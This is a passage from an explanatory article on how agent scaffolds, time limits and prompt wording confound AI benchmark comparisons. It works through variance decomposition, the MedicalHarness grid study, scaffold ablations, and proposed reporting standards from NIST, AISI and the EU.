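Closing a path can also change what the test demands. ComtradeBench's new scaffold, for example, required models to write out every record themselves. But it also showed how reliable each model was. Over five tasks with ten runs each, GPT-5 averaged 93.0 out of 100 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 92.4, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0, while Haiku's worst scored 78.7.

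No agent can work without a scaffold, and every test needs some limit on time or tokens. For conditions like these, evaluators need one of the other methods.

### Holding the condition fixed in a stable range

An evaluator can give every model the same time limit, memory and prompt. This costs almost nothing, but in practice conditions drift, for example when a server slows down. If s(c) is the score under condition c, a small change d in the condition changes the score by about

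s′(c) × d,

where s′(c) is the slope of the curve at c. The evaluator should therefore choose a value at which the curve is nearly flat. Suppose that raising a time limit from 10 to 20 minutes adds 12 points to a score, but raising it from 60 to 70 minutes adds only 0.2. If a slow server wastes 5 minutes, the model loses about 6 points under the short limit and 0.1 under the long one. Anthropic's recommended memory range for Terminal-Bench follows the same idea.

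The curve has to be flat for every model in the comparison, and checking this takes extra runs at other settings. A flat curve can also mean that the test no longer measures anything, as when seven models all scored 98.7 under ComtradeBench's old scaffold.

Changing the time limit may affect one conclusion but not another. Wang and colleagues gave each run an hour, then worked out what the results would have been with earlier deadlines. On tasks that required clinical calculations, the gap between scaffolds in the share of runs that produced an answer narrowed from 49 to 29 percentage points as the deadline got later, while the gap in scores stayed at 4 or 5 points. A longer limit might have narrowed the gap in answer rates further, so the hour was not in a stable range for that measure.

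Evaluators also have to decide which settings belong to the thing they are comparing. Wang and colleagues ran the scaffolds largely as released, but changed a few defaults that would have ruined the test. OpenClaw's output limit cut off tool calls in 15 of the 32 calculation tasks, and ZeroClaw stopped offering the model any tools after about 11 rounds. With these limits in place, the test would have measured settings that a user could easily change. Raising them means the results no longer describe the scaffolds exactly as users first install them.

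### Averaging over many settings

Averaging over different set-ups can reduce the part of a test's bias that varies between them, while repeating the same set-up does not reduce the bias. If prompt wordings shift a model's score with a standard deviation of τ, averaging over k randomly chosen wordings leaves an error of about τ/√k. With τ = 4 points, 16 wordings reduce the error to about 1 point. The evaluator must run 16 tests, and averaging does not remove any shift that all the wordings share.

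Yunbei Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffold effects do not average to zero across benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own undisclosed scaffold. They are right if each model always runs under its own company's product, since a good product then helps the same model every time. If all models share a scaffold within each benchmark, its general effect is the same for all of them, and the comparison is affected only by how well the scaffold suits each model. Those differences in fit could average out over many different scaffolds, but not over a few similar ones.

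An average also needs a definition of what it is an average over. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI is part of, addressed this for benchmark questions in a February 2026 report, AI 800-3. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. With n questions and k runs of each, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is

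σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk),

where σ_b is the standard deviation between questions in the model's chance of success, and σ_w is the typical standard deviation between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the first term is absent because the questions are given.

With 198 questions, 8 runs, σ_b = 0.35 and σ_w = 0.25, the 95% margin of error is 1.2 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.0 points for generalized accuracy. More runs would reduce the first margin towards zero but hardly change the second, which would take more questions to reduce. Two models can therefore differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence that they differ at science questions in general.

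### Measuring the condition and correcting for it

Amontons could correct his air thermometer with a barometer because a given change in pressure moved the mercury by the same amount every time. Evaluators could similarly measure how many points a scaffold adds on average and subtract them. They could then correct old results without rerunning the tests.

Correcting for a confound requires measuring the right thing. For example, someone correcting for question difficulty in GPQA-Diamond might use the question writers' difficulty labels, but NIST found that these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. NIST instead used a generalized linear mixed model to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from the results. This gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more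 assumptions about the data.

The correction also has to be the same for every model, which is often false for scaffolds. A full grid can test this.

### Varying the condition in a full grid

In a full grid, every model runs under every scaffold, ideally several times. Each score then splits into five parts:

score = mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run error,

or, for run r of model m under scaffold h,

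yₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ.

Here μ is the average of all scores. The model effect αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and the scaffold effect βₕ is the scaffold's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is the average for a model-scaffold pair minus these three terms, and the run error εₘₕᵣ is a single run's score minus its pair's average.

An invented example with two models and two scaffolds shows how this works. For now, take the four scores as exact.

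| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 64 | 62 | 63 |
| Average | 62 | 66 | 64 |

The model effects are +1 for A and −1 for B. The scaffold effects are −2 for scaffold 1 and +2 for scaffold 2. Without any interaction, A would score 64 + 1 − 2 = 63 under scaffold 1, but it scores 60, so the interaction for that pair is −3. The interaction is +3 for A under scaffold 2, +3 for B under scaffold 1, and −3 for B under scaffold 2.

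To compare the sizes of the effects, statisticians square and add them. With M models, H scaffolds and R runs per pair, the sums of squares are:

- model: H × R × Σαₘ², here 2 × 1 × (1 + 1) = 4
- scaffold: M × R × Σβₕ², here 2 × 1 × (4 + 4) = 16
- interaction: R × Σγₘₕ², here 1 × (9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 36
- run error: Σεₘₕᵣ², here 0

They add up to 56, which is also the sum of the squared differences between the four scores and their average (16 + 36 + 0 + 4). The two totals are equal whenever every pair has the same number of runs, because the cross terms then cancel. The interaction accounts for 64% of the variation, the scaffold for 29% and the model for 7%.

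Now suppose someone knows the scores under scaffold 1 and wants to estimate the scores under scaffold 2. Scaffold 2 adds 4 points on average, so adding 4 to each score gives 64 for A and 68 for B. The real scores are 70 and 62, so the estimate is 6 points too low for A and 6 points too high for B. No single correction can be right for both, because changing the scaffold raises A's score by 10 points and lowers B's by 2.

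The ranking also reverses, since B leads by 4 points under scaffold 1 and A leads by 8 under scaffold 2. A's lead is the difference between the model effects (2) plus the difference between the interactions (−6 under scaffold 1 and +6 under scaffold 2). With two models and two scaffolds, the order reverses whenever the interaction's sum of squares is larger than the model's. The scaffold effect does not affect the order, however large it is, because it is the same for both models.

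### Interaction or chance?

If each pair runs only once, nobody can tell the interaction from run error. Suppose instead that each score in the example is the average of two runs. This doubles the sums of squares to 8, 32 and 72. If the two runs of each pair lie 4 points apart, every run is 2 points from its average, and the run error's sum of squares over the eight runs is 8 × 2² = 32.

A significance test divides each sum by the number of independent comparisons behind it, one for the interaction and four for the run error. That gives 72 and 8, a ratio of 9. The usual threshold for a grid of this size is 7.7, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs were 6 points apart, the ratio would be 4, and the reversal could easily be due to chance.

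Yunbei Zhang and colleagues tested three similar models under three scaffolds, and their results show that even a small interaction can matter. They report that the variance in scores was 7.8 times as large between scaffolds as between models. Splitting the variation in their nine published averages gives 88% for the scaffold, 9% for the interaction (including run error) and 3% for the model, so the interaction is three times as large as the model effect. When they compared each pair of models under each pair of scaffolds, the order reversed in six of nine cases. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, so chance may explain them.

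Their ratio of 7.8 does not reveal how large the interaction is. Wang and colleagues prove that the average variance between scaffolds is

(scaffold sum of squares + interaction sum of squares)/N,

where N is the number of runs in the grid. For the average variance between models, the model's sum of squares takes the place of the scaffold's. In the invented example, these are (16 + 36)/4 = 13 and (4 + 36)/4 = 10. The interaction adds the same amount to both, so whichever of the two is larger, an evaluator still has to look at the interaction separately.

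### What a grid costs

The number of runs is the product of the numbers of models, scaffolds, tasks and repeats. Yao and colleagues needed 20,454 runs for Harness-Bench, although they ran each combination only once. Runs on the models they reached through paid services cost about $0.25 each on average, or about $4,000 in all. Running each combination three times would have tripled that cost, and longer tasks cost far more.

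The researchers also checked whether the fit between models and scaffolds was real by choosing the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and testing it on other tasks. Compared with using one good scaffold for all the models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points. Some pairs still fit very badly. Qwen3.8-27B under the Goose scaffold would have scored 50.3 if the model and scaffold effects simply added up, but it scored 25.9. A shared scaffold that works well avoids such failures without being tailored to each model.

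Yunbei Zhang and colleagues regard two models and two scaffolds as the smallest valid grid, with the task order, scoring program, model settings and stopping rules held constant. The scaffolds must differ in something likely to matter, such as how they shorten the conversation or report errors. A grid this small can reveal a reversal, but it provides little evidence about scaffolds outside it.

### MedicalHarness

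A larger grid appeared in October 2026. Wang and colleagues selected 107 medical tasks of four kinds:

- 32 tasks in which the agent chooses the right clinical calculators and finds the inputs in a patient's record
- 23 questions about something recorded long ago in a history of 70 to 100 consultations
- 28 data workflows, such as finding every clinical trial for which a patient is eligible
- 24 browser tasks, such as resolving an insurer's refusal to pay

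Five open models ran all 107 tasks under each of five scaffolds (OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code). Each combination ran three times with different random seeds (numbers that set the random choices), for a total of 5 × 5 × 107 × 3 = 8,025 runs. Each model kept the same context size and serving software under all five scaffolds.

This is how the variation in scores divides up:

| Tasks | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run error |
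|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Long histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser tasks | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the scaffold and the interaction together account for 24%, or about a quarter.

Part of that quarter is chance, because three runs per pair do not fully average out the run error. Run error should add 16/50 of its own share to the interaction and 4/50 to the scaffold effect. (The 16 is (5 − 1) × (5 − 1), the 4 is 5 − 1, and the 50 is 5 × 5 × (3 − 1).) With an average run error of 18.2%, these additions are 5.8 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves about 17% for real effects of the scaffold. For the data workflows, chance would explain 12.7 of the interaction's 14.1 points.

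The shares also depend on which models are included. With all five models, scores on every kind of task varied more between models than between scaffolds, but with only the three main models, scores on the long histories varied more between scaffolds.

No scaffold was best for every model and task type, but most leads were small. The best scaffold beat the second best by more than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In both cases, the best scaffold was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS-120B.

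Much of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the agent delivered an answer at all. For the calculations and the long histories, Wang and colleagues compared the scaffolds on questions that all five had answered. In eight of ten cases, the scores then differed by only 2 to 6 points, while the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points. Their scorer also accepted answers that the agent gave in its final message instead of the required file. Without that rule, Nemotron-3.5's scores on the long histories would have fallen from 55–71% to 20–43%, and the ranking of the scaffolds would have changed for some models.

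### Switching off one mechanism at a time

A grid of finished products can show that scaffolds differ, but not which part causes the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore built a simple scaffold with three parts that they could change separately. It summarized older parts of the conversation, kept a written plan in view, and showed the model all its tools directly. They tested the complete scaffold and three variants, each with one part changed. The third variant made the model search for a tool and then call it through a general command, instead of listing the tools directly.

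The rows for complete scaffolds give scores in percent, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

| Version | Calculation | Long histories | Data workflows | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, complete | 10 | 88 | 12 | 44 |
| No summaries | +1 | −12 | −4 | −39 |
| No plan | −2 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Tools behind a search | 0 | −14 | +1 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, complete | 14 | 72 | 6 | 18 |
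| No summaries | −1 | +6 | +2 | −17 |
| No plan | −2 | −1 | +2 | −18 |
| Tools behind a search | −4 | −6 | −4 | −15 |

Summaries mattered most in the browser tasks, where the conversations were longest. Without them, Qwen ran out of space in 67 of 72 runs, but Wang and colleagues had deliberately limited the input to about 65,000 tokens. In the main experiment, where the models had their full context, the commercial and open scaffolds made summaries in only 2 to 5% of runs, so summaries explain little of the difference between those products.

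Planning helped only GPT-OSS with browser tasks. Without a plan, it typically stopped after 63 steps instead of about 176. Qwen's browser score did not change. On the calculations, Qwen's score fell by only 2 points without a plan, but runs without the required output rose from 24 to 47 out of 96.

When Qwen had to search for its tools, it found the right one but then called it by name, which the scaffold rejected. This happened in 95 of its 96 calculation runs. Qwen recovered and got the same score, but used three times as many tokens. Hermes hides its tools in a similar way, and when Wang and colleagues turned this off, Qwen's score on 12 browser tasks rose from 17% to 50%.

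Some of the changes in the table are uncertain. GPT-OSS's losses on the browser tasks varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 9 to 14 points. Changing one part at a time can also miss the effect of parts that do the same job. If a plan and a summary both list what the model still has to do, removing only one may do no harm, even if removing both would. Testing every combination of three parts would reveal this, but it takes eight versions of the scaffold instead of four.

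### The limit of a common scaffold

Few evaluators can afford a grid, so most use one scaffold for every model. In terms of the decomposition, A's lead over B under a common scaffold h₀ is

(α_A − α_B) + (γ_Aₕ₀ − γ_Bₕ₀),

plus run error. The scaffold's general effect has gone, which makes the comparison fair in one sense. The second bracket remains, and no number of repeats removes it. The result is a fair ranking of the models under that scaffold. It is a ranking of the models in general only if the interactions are small compared with the differences between them.

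Yunbei Zhang and colleagues accept two designs as valid, a common scaffold and a grid. One of their examples of a scaffold that suits some models better than others is weaker than it looks. On SWE-bench Pro, a search assistant called WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points to the models' scores and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If both models had the assistant, gains this similar could reverse only a lead of about a tenth of a point. If only one had it, the reversal does not show that the assistant suits one model better than the other.

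An easy improvement is to run the top few models under a second scaffold of a different design. If the leader stays ahead by more than the margin of error, its top ranking no longer depends on results from a single scaffold. The evaluator would need an equivalence test to claim that the choice of scaffold makes no practical difference.

### What evaluators have to publish

Readers can compare two scores only if they know which conditions differed. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold under seven headings:

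| Heading | What the card describes |
|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, how it is isolated, limits on steps and tasks |
| Tools | The list of tools, their formats and error messages |
| Context | Size limit, rules for shortening and retrieving text, lasting memory |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop, rules for retries and for asking for help |
| Observability | What the scaffold logs |
| Verification | Checks on the output, self-checks, detection of faults |
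| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, points where a person must approve |

They want evaluators who run a grid to publish the variance between models and between scaffolds, the number of reversals, and the size of the interaction relative to run error. They acknowledge that a card may not stop a company from choosing the scaffold that makes its model look best.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a "validity card" for the benchmark. It records whether the scorer can distinguish good work from bad and whether the model makes the decisions the benchmark is supposed to test, marking each check as passed, failed or not probed. A score counts as evidence of the model's ability only if both checks pass and the run can be repeated. τ-bench has a sound scorer but an uncontrolled scaffold, so its scores describe the whole system. The original ComtradeBench measured only how well an agent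 reported on its own work.

Version numbers belong in any such record. Claude Code updates itself, and it moved from version 2.1.267 to 2.1.270 during the MedicalHarness study. Wang and colleagues kept one version for each model, so the updates did not affect comparisons between scaffolds, but a comparison between two models under Claude Code could involve slightly different versions.

### Official guidance

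NIST's voluntary document AI 800-2 gives general advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST released a first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). CAISI also recommends that each benchmark state what agents may and may not do, because a score from an agent that could search the web is hard to compare with one from an agent that could not.

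The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. AISI expects the agreement to make evaluations by different organisations easier to compare. The Network asks evaluators to record the model version and provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts, and the settings for generating and scoring answers. It also asks them to keep complete logs, including those of any model that acted as judge, to state whether the model's safety filters were on, and to include a margin of error in published results.

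The Network also wants evaluators to separate the questions they use for tuning from those they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% for the final score. UK AISI's elicitation protocol gives the details. On a small benchmark, this split leaves few questions for the final score. GPQA-Diamond would have only 40 to 59, and at an accuracy of 77% the standard error would rise from 3.0 points to between 5.5 and 6.7. The Network says that the number of questions matters more than the percentages.

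It recommends using the small first set to check whether results roughly match published scores, since a large discrepancy may mean that a provider is running the model badly. Five questions can reveal that a model is returning empty answers, but they are too few to distinguish a score of 77% from one of 65%. Evaluators who look for faults only when a score is lower than they hoped would also miss faults that raise scores.

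The Network's document does not cover tests of agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to NIST's draft and an example protocol by METR for guidance on designing scaffolds. In August 2026, NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for evaluating many kinds of AI, including agents. Each organisation adapts the method to its own goals. That flexibility suits a company testing its own product, but two companies that each design their own test will not get comparable scores.

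The European Union's rules concern dangerous capabilities more than leaderboards. Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), each company that signs the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way it expects customers to use the model. Examples include changes to scaffolds, tools, prompts and computing budgets.

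A single score under a common scaffold would rarely meet both demands, so a company would usually need to publish at least two scores for the same model, each with its own scaffold and budget.
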